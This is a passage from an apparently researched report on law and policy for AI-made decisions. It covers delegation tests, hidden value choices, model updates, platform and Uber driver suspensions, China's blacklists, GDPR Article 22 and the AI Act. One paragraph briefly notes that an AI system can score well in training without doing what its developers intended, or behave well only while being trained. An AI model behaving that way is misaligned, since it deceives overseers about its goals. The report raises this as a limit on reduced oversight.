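A retailer's board could instruct managers to apply whatever pay bands a model sets for all its shops. The model's output would then bind the managers, but the directors could repeal the instruction at their next meeting. Shareholders could make the arrangement harder to undo by writing it into the company's constitution, which in the United Kingdom usually takes a 75% vote to change. The company could also promise a lender to follow the model, so that departing from it would breach a contract.

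British directors must exercise independent judgement, but they may follow a valid agreement or a provision in the company's constitution that restricts their discretion. Directors bound in this way to follow an AI model would still be responsible for choosing it carefully, and they could not use it as an excuse for breaking the law. In effect, they would decide which model to use and whether to keep it, instead of setting each year's pay bands. The requirement for human directors therefore ensures that someone is answerable for a policy, even if an AI chose it.

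### Tests for delegating power

Legislatures have long delegated policy on matters such as pollution and drug safety to expert agencies, and then had to make sure the agencies didn't pursue aims of their own. Caputo (2025) argues in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* that the rules US law developed for this problem could guide delegation to AI. The paper is about using AI to govern AI, but its tests also suit other kinds of policy.

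| Test | What US law requires | What it would mean for an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligible principle | Congress must give the agency a principle to follow | People state the aim and limits of the task |
| Major questions | Congress must clearly authorise decisions of great significance | People keep the largest decisions or delegate them in explicit terms |
| True reasons | The agency must defend its decision on the grounds it actually acted on | The stated reasons must be the ones that produced the result |
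| Hard look | The agency must consider the whole record of evidence | The system must deal with contrary evidence and alternatives |
| Public comment | The agency must publish most proposed rules and consider objections | People can object before the policy applies to them |

Caputo applies the tests to an AI company deciding when a new model needs a comprehensive safety evaluation. An AI could do the research and propose a threshold if it had clear guidance and followed a set procedure, but an accountable person might still have to accept or reject the proposal. Caputo also suggests reserving critical risk thresholds for people, or for AI under close human instruction. The two positions are compatible as long as the AI only proposes the threshold.

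A hypothetical transport policy shows how the tests work together. Suppose a government wants an AI to set the maximum number of hours that a truck driver may drive in a day. The current limit is 11 hours, and the AI estimates the effects of lowering it:

| Daily limit | Deaths per year | Extra freight cost per year | Cost of each further death avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 hours | 500 | None | – |
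| 10 hours | 440 | $600 million | $10 million |
| 9 hours | 410 | $1.2 billion | $20 million |

An instruction to set a limit "in the public interest" might well count as an intelligible principle, because US courts have accepted equally broad phrases, but it would leave the AI to choose among all three limits. A more useful instruction would be to choose the strictest limit at which each further death avoided costs no more than $15 million. Anyone could then check that the answer is 10 hours.

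The major questions test is whether a decision is too important to delegate without explicit permission. Moving a limit by an hour within a range that legislators have approved probably isn't too important, but deciding whether computers should replace human truck drivers almost certainly is, even if somebody presents it as a detail of the same safety policy.

To apply the true reasons test, the government could run the system again with crash figures that show no benefit from shorter days. If the AI still proposed 10 hours, the crash figures were not the real reason.

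The next step would be a hard look at what the estimates leave out. If drivers work shorter days, companies may have to use more trucks and less experienced drivers, which could cause some of the crashes the policy is meant to prevent. Public comments might add information missing from every dataset, such as drivers' reports that they have nowhere safe to park when their hours run out. Finally, an official would accept or reject the proposal and answer for the choice.

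The tests are harder to pass in practice than this example suggests. Caputo hopes that researchers will learn to inspect an AI's reasoning more directly, but until they can do so reliably, the requirement that an AI give its true reasons will remain the hardest to verify. The analogy with agencies is also incomplete, because Congress delegates to an agency, which would then delegate to an AI. A US appeals court held in 2004 that agencies may usually delegate decisions to their own staff but need permission from Congress to delegate them to outsiders. A commercial model that an outside company owns and updates doesn't clearly belong to either group.

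Porto Alegre's council would do badly on these tests if it had been delegating power to ChatGPT. Rosário's request stated a clear aim, but nobody asked why the deadline should be 30 days or what it would cost. The council's vote still made the law valid, so a valid vote is weak evidence that a law was drafted with care.

### Hidden value choices

In the trucking example, the best limit depends on how much money a government should spend to prevent a death. It is 11 hours if that amount is below $10 million, 10 hours if it is between $10 million and $20 million, and 9 hours if it is above $20 million. If the AI reported only that the best limit is 10 hours, its answer would sound like a finding about road safety alone.

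In a 2026 article, Caputo warns of "values laundering", in which a political choice passes through a technical system and comes out looking neutral. Caputo distinguishes three kinds of government work and considers AI most suitable for the first, making large numbers of individual decisions under fairly definite criteria. For technical rules, AI can make the evidence easier to examine. For disputes about values, such as privacy against security, Caputo thinks AI should show people the trade-offs and leave the choice to them.

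People hide value choices too, and Caputo acknowledges that scientific advisers can do so behind the apparent neutrality of science. But a conventional cost-benefit analysis at least includes a figure for the value of a life, which a critic can find and dispute. If an official asks a language model for "a reasonable limit", the model may weigh lives against costs without anyone having chosen or written down the weights. Another supplier's model might weigh them differently, as happened with the advice on breaking contracts.

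Caputo would require agencies to put such choices on the record, including the weight given to each factor and the error rates they accept. In the truck drivers' case, publishing the table and the $15 million figure would be enough. This remedy works well when people know which values are involved. It would have been harder in Porto Alegre, where the value choice was in an extra clause nobody had requested, or with SKAI, whose criteria for a good investment may come partly from 17 years of other people's decisions. In such cases, an agency or company could generate drafts with several models and compare them. Where the drafts differ, someone probably has a choice to make, although the comparison would not reveal a choice if all the models shared the same bias.

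### Would a well-aligned system need less oversight?

An AI system is aligned if it reliably pursues the goals people intend it to pursue. Caputo argues that aligned systems would need less oversight than officials do. Much administrative procedure exists because officials have goals of their own, such as promotion or an easier day, and nobody can observe their motives directly. If engineers could verify that an AI was pursuing the goals in a statute, courts could drop some of the procedures designed to catch officials who pursue other goals.

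This argument is reasonable when people have already settled the goals. An aligned Diella would not take bribes or favour a cousin's company, and checking for those faults takes a lot of effort in procurement. Caputo acknowledges that alignment methods are immature, and that a system can score well in training without doing what its developers wanted, or behave well only because it is in training. Public participation would be necessary even if the methods worked, because procedures also give people a say.

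The argument is much weaker when the goal is in dispute, as it often is in policy. Someone would still have to tell a perfectly aligned system how much preventing a death is worth. Samruk-Kazyna has a similar problem. According to Smolina, Tokayev wants its companies to be more commercially efficient while also giving them new infrastructure and social responsibilities. Those aims conflict when a railway line loses money but serves a remote town, and making SKAI follow its instructions more faithfully would not determine which should take priority.

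### Updates that change the policy

Even if people approve a system's values, its next version may have different ones. Caputo proposes that agencies keep a "Model and System Dossier" for each important AI system, recording its purpose, test results, known weaknesses, changes and the people responsible for it. US agencies have reported more than 3,600 uses of AI, 445 of them "high-impact", so keeping the dossiers would take substantial work. Courts would presume that the technical parts of a decision were reasonable if the agency had completed a proper audit. Caputo accepts that the proposal fails if the cost of audits rises as fast as the systems' complexity.

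An auditor can measure how often a benefits system makes mistakes, but can only report which values a policy system applies. A court that relied heavily on audits might therefore approve an agency's choice of values because the agency had documented it well.

The proposal's most useful part for policy is its rule about updates. If a new version noticeably changes the outcomes, the reasoning or which groups lose out, the agency must announce and explain the change. If it alters the standard that people have to meet, the agency must follow the procedure for amending a rule. For example, if an update led the trucking system to propose 9 hours on the same evidence, it would in effect raise the value placed on a life from about $15 million to at least $20 million. Drivers should be able to object to that as they could to any other change in the law.

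Company boards have no equivalent rule. Kazakhstan's government elects Samruk-Kazyna's directors for up to three years, but a software update could change how SKAI votes overnight. Before installing an update, the company could run the old and new versions on every matter SKAI has voted on. If the new version votes differently on several of them, the government would have good reason to treat it as a new candidate and hold another election.

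## How do automated systems judge and penalise personal conduct?

Automated systems already penalise people for speeding, breaking a website's rules or supposedly cheating passengers. They are most reliable when the rule is exact and a device can measure what happened, as with speed, and less reliable when software has to interpret what a person did. When users in the EU appeal against an online platform's decision about their post or account, the platform reverses it about 30% of the time.

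The process usually has four steps: detection, classification, penalty and appeal. Systems differ mainly in when someone who could stop the penalty looks at the case.

| Setting | Detection | Classification | Penalty | Where a person comes in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed camera | Radar or timed photographs | Software compares the speed with the limit | A fine, sometimes with licence points | Often a short check of the image, then a hearing if the driver objects |
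| Online platform | Software scans posts, or users report them | Software or staff compare the post with the platform's rules | Removal of the post or suspension of the account | Mainly on appeal |
| Ride-hailing app | Trip data and customer ratings | Software applies fraud rules or a minimum rating | Suspension or loss of the account | Disputed in court |
| China's court blacklist | A court judgment goes unpaid | A court decides whether the debtor is evading it | No flights or high-speed trains | Before the penalty, which software then enforces |

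### Speed and red-light cameras

Suppose two cameras stand 2 km apart on a road with a limit of 100 km/h. A car that keeps to the limit takes at least 72 seconds to travel between them, so a car that takes 60 seconds has averaged 120 km/h. If the cameras' clocks disagreed by a tenth of a second, the measured speed would change by only 0.2 km/h. Nobody has to judge whether the driving was reasonable, and the driver can dispute little except the equipment and the number plate.

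The camera identifies a car, but the law may hold the driver responsible. New York City largely avoids this problem by making the owner liable for a $50 penalty after a technician has certified the images. In Britain, speeding also puts points on the driver's licence, so the police write to the car's registered keeper, who has 28 days to name the driver. The driver can then usually pay a fixed penalty or let a court decide. The camera's finding therefore doesn't bind a driver who goes to court, though the risk of a larger fine gives most people a good reason to pay.

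An accurate speed reading can still produce a wrong penalty if the system applies the wrong limit. In December 2025 National Highways, the company that runs England's motorways, admitted that a short delay between some cameras and the electronic signs showing variable limits had caused about 2,650 false activations since 2021. A driver who remembered the sign correctly would have struggled to prove it because the camera had recorded a different limit.

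Red-light cameras depend on timing in the same way. In 2014 Chicago's inspector general found that the city had issued about 77,000 tickets after yellow lights that were up to a tenth of a second shorter than the three-second minimum. The tickets cost drivers about $7.7 million.

Phone use by drivers is harder to detect on camera, because a hand near an ear might be holding a phone, a wallet or nothing. In New South Wales, AI picks out suspicious photographs and people check them before the state issues a fine. Even a very accurate detector can need this human check if few drivers commit the offence.

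### False alarms when offences are rare

A hypothetical platform has 100,000 users, of whom 1 in 1,000 is running a scam. Its detector flags 99% of scammers (its sensitivity) and 1% of innocent users (its false-positive rate). It therefore catches 99 of the 100 scammers but also flags 999 of the 99,900 innocent users, about ten for each scammer it catches.

If s is the sensitivity, f the false-positive rate and r the share of users who offend, the share of flags that are right is:

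sr / (sr + f(1 − r))

Here that is only 9%, although the platform could truthfully advertise a detector that classifies 99% of users correctly. The same detector does much better where offending is common:

| Users who offend | Offenders flagged per 100,000 users | Innocent users flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99 | 999 | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 990 | 990 | 50% |
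| 1 in 10 | 9,900 | 900 | 92% |

If 1 user in 1,000 offends, engineers would have to cut the false-positive rate from 1% to about 0.01% for nine in ten flags to be correct. Adding a second check is often easier. If a reviewer is only as accurate as the detector but makes independent mistakes, the two together would penalise 98 scammers and about 10 innocent users. The review helps much less if it relies on the same misleading evidence as the detector.

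A flag that is right 9% of the time is a poor reason to close an account, but it may justify a milder response, such as asking the user for proof of identity.

### Removed posts and suspended accounts

Large platforms handle too much material for people to review all of it before acting. TikTok removed about 190 million videos worldwide from April to June 2025, roughly 86% of them by automation, according to its enforcement report. It later restored about 7.5 million, or 4% of the number removed.

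In the EU, platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed over about two years, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). This is much higher than TikTok's 4%, which also counts removals that nobody challenged. Neither figure is an error rate, for the same reasons as with Australia's aged-care reviews.

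The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, allows a platform to remove a post automatically. The platform must give reasons and disclose whether it used automation. Article 20 gives the user at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the decision on the complaint, and the platform may not make it "solely on the basis of automated means". Small companies are generally exempt.

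The DSA therefore guarantees a human review but no human override, and a post about tomorrow's demonstration may be useless by the time someone restores it. The rule also allows superficial reviews, because software can still sort the complaints and suggest answers, and Article 20 sets no minimum time for considering them. Cost is a fairly weak excuse for hurrying, though. At two minutes each, 165 million appeals over two years would occupy about 1,700 full-time reviewers across all the platforms.

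Users can also take a dispute to an independent settlement body, whose decision does not bind the platform. In the first half of 2025, these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. Very few users take a dispute this far, so the percentage is weak evidence about ordinary decisions. One of these bodies, the Appeals Centre, disagreed with about 65% of the removals it considered under rules on restricted goods and services.

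Account suspensions are harder to review from outside, because a reviewer can't decide whether someone deserved to lose an account without seeing what they posted. The Appeals Centre's *Transparency Report* (2026) states that in the vast majority of these disputes, platforms are unable or unwilling to supply the content the Centre needs.

Platforms' reports on removals used to be hard to compare because each platform chose its own format and categories. The first reports in a common format came out in February 2026, according to the European Commission's *DSA brings transparency*. They make it easier to compare how much each platform removes, but a high number could mean more bad posts or worse software. A regulator could learn more by having people judge a random sample of removals, including those nobody appealed.

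### Why private rules bind

In the first half of 2025, 99% of platforms' moderation decisions in the EU enforced their own terms and conditions, rather than removing content that someone had reported as illegal. A platform's terms are only a contract, but it can enforce them by disabling a user's login, which leaves the user to sue while locked out.

A platform's power over people depends on what they lose when they leave. Someone banned from a discussion forum can often join a similar one in minutes. A seller banned from a large marketplace may lose years of customer reviews, which another site won't accept, and a driver may lose most of their income.

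People may also obey to avoid a penalty that is never imposed. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) describes research by Human Rights Watch in a dozen countries. Drivers said they had accepted unsafe rides because refusing could lower their ratings and put their accounts at risk. No rule required them to take those passengers, and they could not appeal because no decision had been made against them.

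### The Uber and Ola rulings

Uber permanently closed the accounts of four drivers for alleged fraud. The messages to three of them gave no details of what they had supposedly done. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber said that software applied dozens of rules to detect possible fraud, and that two members of a risk team then made the decision. Uber also said that internal protocols required the team to consider other facts and circumstances as well as the software's output.

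The drivers relied on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts solely automated decisions, so the case depended on what the risk team had actually done. In 2021 a lower court accepted Uber's description because the drivers had not contested it, and Dutch civil procedure treats uncontested statements as proven (EU Law Analysis, 2021).

On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled for three of the four drivers. Uber said that staff in Krakow had investigated every case by hand, but it did not explain how they had influenced the result. Nobody had contacted the three drivers or heard their side, and there was no example of the team speaking to any blocked driver before deciding whether to close the account. WageIndicator's *April 2023* quotes the court's conclusion that Uber had not shown that the check was much more than "a purely symbolic act".

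The fourth driver lost because Uber had interviewed them before closing the account, which made real human involvement plausible. An interview is good evidence of that because the driver can explain a detour that looks fraudulent on a map, but it isn't conclusive because the interviewer may already have decided. A careful reviewer might also reach the right answer from trip records alone, but after this ruling a company would need to be able to show what the reviewer did, since written instructions to be thorough were not enough.

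The court issued two other rulings that day, one on Uber and one on its rival Ola, about drivers' requests for information on systems that matched drivers with passengers, set fares and estimated the probability of fraud. According to *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), the companies had to disclose the factors behind a decision and their approximate weights, in enough detail for a driver to understand the reasons. Uber and Ola objected that this would expose trade secrets, but the court said that protecting secrets did not justify withholding everything.

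But the court limited the right to an explanation to solely automated decisions. Metikoš criticises this limit because an algorithm can be crucial even when a person makes the final decision. A driver dismissed after a brief but genuine human check could learn less than one dismissed by software alone. Austria's data protection authority had read the same provision more broadly in 2020.

The drivers did not get their explanations promptly. In October 2023 a court found that Uber had failed to comply with the April decision and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of non-compliance, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). The order concerned only two drivers.

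### The €825 million fine

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over automated deactivations between 2018 and 2022. The case grew out of a complaint first made in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 French drivers. *Automated decisions* (2026), published by CNIL, the French regulator that received the complaint, refers to a "complete absence of human intervention" in the decisions.

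The case covered both temporary and permanent suspensions. Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that Uber's systems suspended drivers for apparently taking detours to raise the fare or accepting trips they did not intend to complete. Uber said these suspensions were usually brief. The regulator still considered them serious because suspended drivers earned nothing through the app.

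The authority also found that a computer had permanently closed some accounts because of low customer ratings. Uber says it never automated permanent deactivations and has appealed. It calls the fine disproportionate, partly because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That number understates how many people the case affected, because it covers one year and leaves out the temporary suspensions for suspected fraud. The size of the fine doesn't show how many drivers were harmed either, because the regulator based it on Uber's turnover in 2025. Uber has since stopped the practices, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

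### A person must now decide, in four countries

The European Union adopted a stricter rule for app-based work in 2024. Article 10(5) of its Platform Work Directive requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. The platform must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect, and answer a request for review within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, pay compensation.

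The directive requires human involvement before a penalty is imposed, whereas the DSA requires it only after a complaint. The difference is reasonable because a suspended driver loses income immediately. There is also some evidence that errors are common. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared. The survey relied on workers' own accounts, but even a much lower error rate would be serious for people who depend on each week's pay.

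The rule can cause dangerous delays. If a passenger reports an assault at 3 a.m., the platform needs someone on duty who can suspend the driver, because the directive makes no exception for a short automatic suspension. A large company can afford a night shift, but a small one may struggle to. Platforms might also technically comply by having staff approve suspensions in bulk. Article 10(5) does not specify what the person must examine, so the Amsterdam court's demand for proof of a real check will probably remain important.

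EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*, reported that only four did so in time. They appear to be Italy, Estonia, Slovakia and Lithuania. Workers elsewhere in the EU must for now rely mainly on the GDPR and existing national law.

The human-decision rule also protects self-employed workers. This matters in the Netherlands because the Amsterdam Court of Appeal declined in January 2026 to treat all Uber drivers as employees, according to Eurofound's *Uber ruling* (2026).

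A platform can also penalise people without suspending them. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled against a Deliveroo system that reduced riders' access to shifts if they had missed work, even if they had been ill or on strike. A Dutch foundation is now suing Uber over automated pay and ride allocation. WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie* alleges that Uber makes both kinds of decision solely by automated means, and that this is unlawful. The foundation's economists estimate that 48% of drivers in a Dutch sample earned less per hour as a result, losing €7,508 a year on average. These are the claimant's preliminary figures, and lower pay is not necessarily a punishment. But a driver who gets fewer good offers after refusing a ride may never find out whether the refusal was the reason.

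### China's social credit system

In China, "social credit" is a collective name for official records, blacklists and local schemes, many of which deal with companies that break regulations. Contrary to popular belief, the government does not use AI to give every citizen a national score that changes with their behaviour. People also confuse social credit with Sesame Credit, a commercial score from the company behind the payment app Alipay.

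The best-known blacklist enforces court judgments. If someone can pay a judgment debt but refuses, or hides assets to avoid paying, a court can list them as a "dishonest" debtor. The person then cannot buy plane tickets or seats on high-speed trains, among other restrictions. Someone who disputes the listing can ask the court to correct it and, if the court refuses, apply to a higher court. The Supreme People's Court reports that Chinese courts added about 2.46 million entries to the list in 2024, while about 2.82 million came off through what it calls credit repair.

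Most of the automation comes after the court's decision. A booking system only has to check whether an identity number is on the list, so it needs no AI and doesn't assess character. The penalty is still very effective because nobody at the ticket counter has to be persuaded to enforce it, but this means that a mistaken listing takes effect just as efficiently as a correct one.

Some local pilots came closer to the popular picture. The city of Rongcheng started residents on 1,000 points, added points for good deeds such as volunteering and deducted them for misconduct such as traffic offences. High scorers could get benefits such as discounts. These schemes varied widely, and many offered mainly rewards. In December 2020, the central government told authorities that penalties for "dishonesty" must have a basis in law or central policy, which limited the penalties cities could create themselves.

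### What the EU's ban on social scoring covers

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned some forms of social scoring by governments and companies. The ban applies when an AI system evaluates or classifies people over a period of time, using their social behaviour or their known, inferred or predicted personal characteristics. The resulting score must also lead to harmful treatment that occurs in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or that is unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour.

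A city that used AI to score tenants on their late library books and social media posts, then refused them housing, would probably meet the first condition. A ride-hailing app that suspends drivers for bad driving uses the data in a related context, so the ban would apply only if the suspension was unjustified or disproportionate. Permanently removing a driver for slightly below-average ratings might meet that test. The maximum fine is €35 million or, for a company, 7% of its worldwide annual turnover if that is higher.

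The EU's ban on AI social scoring would probably not cover much of what China does. China's debtor blacklist can keep people off trains for an unrelated debt, but a court puts them on it without an AI score. Even a points scheme like Rongcheng's might fall outside the ban if its software only added and subtracted points according to a published table, because simple rules-based software generally does not count as AI in EU law. A European city that copied the scheme would still have to comply with data protection and human rights law.

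## When does the law require a human decision?

EU law comes closest to a general requirement that people make important decisions. Companies and public bodies may not make significant decisions about someone solely by computer, unless a contract, a statute or the person's consent provides an exception. When an exception applies, the law guarantees only a human review afterwards. The UK has allowed most automated decisions since February 2026, as long as a human review is available. American constitutional cases have depended more on whether the person affected can check and dispute the result than on who decides.

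### Article 22, element by element

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, interprets this right as a "prohibition in principle" in *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), so a company can violate it even if nobody objects.

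The prohibition applies only if there is a decision, the decision is based solely on automated processing, and its effect is serious enough.

The GDPR does not define "decision", and the CJEU interprets the word broadly enough to include calculating a credit score. But the decision has to concern a particular person. A variable speed limit on a German motorway applies to every driver on the road, with no assessment of individuals, so Article 22 probably does not cover it. Article 22 also does not protect companies. If a computer refuses a licence to a building firm, the firm would have to rely on administrative law.

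"Automated processing" includes simple rules-based software as well as AI. "Solely" is the hardest word to apply, because nearly every system involves people in some way.

Legal effects include a tax bill or the loss of a benefit. The GDPR's preamble lists the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention as examples of "similarly significant" effects. The effect of an ordinary online advertisement would usually be too trivial to count. A separate EU directive has a similar rule for police forces and criminal courts.

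### Exceptions and safeguards

An organisation may automate a significant decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents.

The contract exception depends on what "necessary" means. In 2018 guidelines, Europe's data protection authorities said automation is not necessary if an equally effective and less intrusive method exists. They accepted that an employer with tens of thousands of applications might have to sort them by computer. A lender with 20 applications a day would find necessity much harder to prove, since an employee could read them.

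Consent must be freely given, so it is a weak basis for decisions by employers and public authorities, because someone who needs a job or a benefit cannot easily refuse. Governments therefore mostly rely on legislation, as Germany does for tax assessments.

When an automated decision is based on a contract or consent, Article 22 gives the person at least the right to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. For decisions authorised by legislation, the article mentions only "suitable measures", but the CJEU held that these must include the same three safeguards. A European parliament could therefore remove an official's power to override the system, but it would still have to provide human review.

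That review presumably must be able to change the result. Australia's aged-care reviews apparently cannot correct a fault in the algorithm itself, so an EU country that copied them would have trouble showing that people could really contest the decision. The country would also need a stronger justification for using health data, because automated decisions based on sensitive data require either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

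### When a credit score is the decision

SCHUFA, a German company, calculates how likely people are to repay loans. A lender turned down a woman the CJEU calls OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA for her data, it told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said it made no decisions, because its clients chose whom to lend to.

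If SCHUFA was right, OQ had nobody to ask for an explanation. SCHUFA would not owe her one because it had not decided anything, and the lender could not give her one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

In December 2023 the CJEU closed this gap by ruling that the score itself is a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. Producing such a score is therefore unlawful unless one of the three exceptions applies. The German court doubted that national law provided one, because the German statute regulated how lenders use scores but not how agencies create them. The CJEU left that question to the German court.

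Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, notes that the CJEU relied on the German court's description of how lenders behave. The ruling therefore does not make every credit score a decision. Suppose one bank refuses everyone who scores below 90, while another also considers income and savings and often lends to people who score 80. A score of 80 could count as a decision at the first bank but not at the second. The credit agency has to find out how each client uses its scores before it can tell which rules it must follow.

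Under the ruling, a recommendation that is binding in practice has legal consequences. The test is how much the lender relies on the score, regardless of the score's accuracy. If banks follow a score in 99% of cases because they have checked it carefully and found it excellent, the score still largely determines who gets a loan.

The same reasoning could apply well beyond credit. If an employer uses an outside company's software to rank applicants and interviews only the top ten, the ranking largely determines who is rejected, and the software company might have to justify the ranking under Article 22.

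### What counts as an explanation?

The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions covered by Article 22. In February 2025 the CJEU explained what this means in a case about a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. An Austrian operator had refused the customer because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes that her credit score was actually good.

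According to the CJEU's summary of the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure it actually applied so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Sending them the algorithm is not enough. It may help to say how far different data would have changed the result.

For example, a lender could tell an applicant, "We refused you because you have lived at your address for four months. We would have accepted you after twelve months with the same income and payment history." The applicant can check whether the four months is correct and knows what would change the result. A page of regression equations would be more complete but much less useful to most people. By this standard, publishing the formula behind Australia's aged-care tool would not be enough to explain an individual result.

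Migrants are more likely to have moved recently, so the model may treat them unfairly. The twelve-month answer does not show whether it does, and a regulator would have to compare many applicants to find out.

Companies often object that explanations would reveal trade secrets. The CJEU requires them to give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. National law cannot automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is involved. This is a sensible compromise, although a regulator without technical staff might struggle to tell which details the company needs to protect.

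### The proposal to loosen Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. The new text would have listed the cases in which solely automated decisions are allowed, instead of starting with a right not to be subject to them. It kept the three exceptions, but an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it.

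At present, a lender that receives 20 applications a day has to explain why an employee cannot read them. Under the Commission's text, an employee's ability to read them would no longer count against automation. Applicants would keep their right to human intervention, but could use it only after the computer had refused them.

EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, objected that the proposal moved away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. Reordering the text matters less than EDRi suggests, because automation would still be lawful only in the listed cases. The change to the contract exception is more serious, because private companies could use that exception for many everyday decisions.

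The governments of the EU countries, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, dropped the change to Article 22 in their first compromise draft in February 2026, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council's June note, *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), does not include Article 22 among the remaining GDPR amendments. The note argues in general terms that simplification should not alter the GDPR's core principles, and reports that many governments were concerned about the lack of an impact assessment.

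Others thought the Council was giving up too much of the reform. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) complained that the Council's drafts gave more power to the regulators whose strict interpretations had created the need for reform. This criticism has some merit for the contract exception, because much of the strictness comes from how the authorities interpret the word "necessary". But clearer examples of when automation is necessary could give companies more certainty without a rule that makes the availability of a human irrelevant.

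The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against (Rudl 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). White's summary of the main GDPR changes (*EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*) does not mention Article 22. The European Parliament must still agree its own position before the two can negotiate. Rudl expects it to do so in February 2027, and its members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments (Rijo 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). The original Article 22 therefore still applies in December 2026, and the Commission's version could return only if the Parliament revived it or the negotiators agreed to it.

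### The AI Act's rules for courts

Unlike the GDPR, which regulates the decision, the EU's AI Act mainly regulates the system. The Act classifies some AI systems as high-risk, including those that help a court to research and interpret facts and law or to apply the law to a case. Similar systems for arbitration and other private dispute resolution are also high-risk if the outcome has legal effects. The category also includes many systems that assess creditworthiness, select job applicants or decide who qualifies for essential public benefits. It excludes systems for purely administrative tasks, such as removing names from judgments.

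A high-risk system is allowed, but its developer must test it, document it, keep records of its operation and design it so that people can oversee it. Under Article 14, the people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, watch for automation bias, reject or reverse an output and stop the system. The organisation using it must choose overseers who have the necessary competence, training and authority.

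These duties require that someone be able to override the system, but they do not generally require anyone to consider each case. Suppose a benefits system issues its decisions at midnight unless an official intervenes. If the official has the training, the information and a working stop button, the system might satisfy Article 14 even if nobody opens a file that night. Article 22 of the GDPR would still apply to those decisions, so the agency would need an exception and a human review.

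The Act is stricter about courts, but only in its preamble, which states that AI may support judges and that the final decision must remain "a human-driven activity". A preamble guides how courts interpret a law but does not create a separate prohibition. The Act's list of high-risk uses refers to systems that "assist" a judicial authority. Read literally, this might not cover a system that replaced the judge, so the more powerful system would be subject to fewer requirements. A court would probably avoid such an odd result. National constitutions and the right to a hearing before an independent tribunal are firmer obstacles to replacing judges with AI.

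The EU AI Act also fills a gap in the GDPR by letting a person ask for an explanation of a significant decision based on a high-risk system's output, even if a human made the final decision. A driver or loan applicant would then have less reason to argue about whether the human check was genuine, as Uber's drivers had to in Amsterdam.

The EU has postponed the high-risk duties for courts, benefits, credit and the other uses on this list from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, a slide deck from the privacy association IAPP, traces the new date to a Council draft of January 2026. Negotiators reached a deal on the AI part of the package on 6 May, and the member states' ambassadors confirmed it a week later, according to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*. Until December 2027, Article 22 remains the main general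 limit on automated decisions about individuals in the EU.

### The United Kingdom chooses review

The UK kept the GDPR's rule when it left the EU. Significant automated decisions originally needed one of the same three justifications, as *Rights related to automated decision making including profiling*, from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, explains. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, as EdLaw's *Automated individual decision-making* records.

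Under the new rules, an organisation may make significant decisions solely by computer if it has an ordinary legal basis for using the data. A British lender that receives 20 applications a day no longer has to show that automation is necessary. But it must tell applicants about the decision and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, remain largely prohibited unless the person explicitly consents or the law provides a strong public-interest reason.

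The safeguards look much like the EU's, but they now justify far more decisions. Their value depends on how many people use them. If British applicants ask for a review as rarely as people in Australian aged care, nearly all automated refusals will stand without a person checking them. This may do little harm when a shop refuses someone an instalment plan, but it could be serious when a landlord's software rejects a tenant.

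The 2025 Act also defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". Organisations must consider how far a decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to assess or predict things about someone. Ministers can, with Parliament's approval, make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement. That lets the law adapt quickly as AI improves, but a government under pressure to cut costs could set a low standard.

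### Due process in the United States

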